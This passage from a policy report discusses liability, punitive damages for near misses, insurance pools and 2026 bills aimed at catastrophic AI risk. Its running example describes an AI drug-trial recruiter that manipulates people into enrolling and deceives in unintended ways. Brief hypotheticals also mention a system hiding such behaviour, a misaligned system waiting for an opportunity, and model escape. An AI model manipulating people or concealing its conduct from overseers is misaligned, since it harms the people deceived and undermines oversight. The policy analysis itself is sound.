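Insurers can cap their losses from a catastrophe, but courts could make developers pay for the risk of one long before it happens. Weil proposes that courts do this after near misses by awarding punitive damages, which developers would pay on top of compensating the victims. In his example, an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial can't find enough by honest means, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their case also reveals that the system deceives people in ways its developers never intended. A more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more harm.

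Suppose the patients' injuries come to $1 million, and the court finds that using such a system also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The award would be

$1 million + (1 ÷ 10,000 × $100 billion) = $11 million

The extra $10 million is the average cost of the disaster the developer risked. This approach could work even with today's low policy limits, because $11 million is well below a $50 million limit. If a developer had a 20% chance of such a case each year and a precaution halved it, the precaution would save whoever paid the damages an average of $1.1 million a year.

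How well Weil's plan works depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. If there are 1,000, a developer that pays a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost for each near miss will, on average, pay the full cost. For a $100 billion catastrophe, that means $100 million per near miss. If there are only ten, the developer must pay $10 billion for each, which many developers couldn't afford. Weil accepts that his proposal would then do little to prevent the largest disasters, and says governments might have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

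Near misses may be rarest for the most frightening risks. A misaligned system that waited for its best opportunity would give no warning. And if the police arrested a group before it released a virus, nobody would have been hurt, so nobody could sue the developer whose model had helped.

Courts would also struggle to establish the probability. If the developer's expert in the drug-trial case said 1 in 1,000,000 and the patients' expert said 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would be $100,000 or $100 million, depending on which estimate the court accepted. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better ways of estimating these risks. Even an award based on a correct estimate might not survive an appeal, because the U.S. Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards should exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation. The multiple in the example is ten, and it would be higher for a near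 miss that did less damage.

Some American states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, because a company that passes the bill to its insurer escapes the punishment. In those states, the developer would pay the $10 million itself and so have a strong reason to look for deceptive systems, while its insurer would stand to lose only the $1 million. Insurers in other states would share that reason unless they excluded punitive damages from their policies. Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages would make AI easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether society would benefit.

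Heavy damages could also lead developers to hide near misses. In American aviation, according to CSIS, pilots and air traffic controllers who report safety problems to a confidential database get some protection from penalties, and they file tens of thousands of reports a year. A law could give developers similar protection for reporting promptly, but it would have to leave victims some other way to prove their case.

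*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a liability regime that also covers near misses. Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for harm from events that caused a catastrophe or "easily could have". They would have to insure that liability, so an insurer would have a reason to study a breach like the one at Hugging Face even if it did little damage.

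### When no one could collect

All these schemes assume that money can still reach the victims. If an AI agent caused a blackout that cost $10 billion, a mutual and an industry pool might together pay the whole bill. An engineered pandemic that cost $10 trillion would exhaust both. The government could then pay only part of the cost, and it would have to tax or borrow from the people who had suffered the losses. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI might leave no court or claimant.

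Victims abroad might receive nothing even if one rich country could afford to pay for the disaster. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that AI systems and their harms cross national borders, but liability rules generally don't. A virus released in one country could kill people in a hundred others, each with its own courts and standards of compensation. Tran finds useful models in the funds that compensate people injured by vaccines and in international agreements on nuclear accidents, but proposes no specific scheme for AI, because rivalry between governments makes a binding agreement unlikely.

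A Common Dreams opinion article, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds are the wrong tools for an existential harm because they depend on someone being able to pay for it afterwards. It calls instead for licences, tests before release and legal power to stop dangerous projects. The argument about payment is strong against relying on insurance alone, but weaker against using insurance where smaller and larger catastrophes share causes.

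Schwarcz and Wolff reach a similar conclusion from the history of cyber insurance. They expect that stricter liability would leave many AI systems no safer, because insurers would help companies avoid lawsuits more than accidents. They would start with mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, and they approve of California's decision to base its 2025 law on disclosure instead of liability. For about twenty years, American regulators left the private sector to collect data on cyberattacks, and Schwarcz and Wolff think everyone would know more about which defences work if the government had required reports from the start.

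They concede that regulators, like insurers, don't know which safeguards work best or how to prevent a catastrophe. Reporting rules would help both learn, but would not by themselves stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to write adequate detailed safety rules for the most capable systems. A regulator with the power to halt a release would still have an advantage over an insurer, because it could act on a danger too large to insure.

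### What lawmakers have done so far

No American law passed in 2026 appears to require developers to insure against catastrophe. Lawmakers have shown more interest in private inspectors:

| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Signed in June 2026; pilot starts in July 2027 | The state may license up to five verifiers; taking part is voluntary, and a certificate counts as evidence in court |
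| Ohio House Bill 628 | In committee in August 2026 | A certificate creates a presumption that the company is not liable |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 | The largest developers must hire licensed verifiers, who report to federal officials |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulating in Congress in November 2026 | Outside evaluators review developers; a judge may halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
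| ARCH Act | Model bill, published in July 2026 | Frontier developers are strictly liable for catastrophic harm |

Ohio's bill would depart furthest from the insurance proposals. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lies to the verifier or concealed dangers, so the developer's insurer would rarely have to pay for a harm the certificate covered. Weil wrote in July that a similar California bill, SB 813, had failed, but CSIS later treated its fate as undecided.

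The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is closest to the strict liability that Trout and Weil want. It treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category the law has long applied to blasting with dynamite. However, it is a model bill for states, and strict liability alone would not ensure that a developer could pay.

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That rule would stop developers from paying for a favorable result, but they could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time, which is the problem Weil describes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could seek to halt a model only over a near-term risk of harm above the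 thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The draft therefore addresses some of the gravest dangers directly, but it relies on a judge rather than an insurer to stop them.

Senators are also negotiating a bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the bill might require developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test their products. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules.

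China has gone further in supporting AI insurance, but its aim is to help companies adopt AI faster. CSIS describes guidelines from March 2026 that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other favoured technologies. Cheaper cover could add to moral hazard unless insurers also required precautions.

Weil thinks Congress could adopt his plan by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. The amendment would have to require developers to carry a specified amount of insurance. If Congress set that amount at $100 million, it would create the shallow mandate that Trout warns against.
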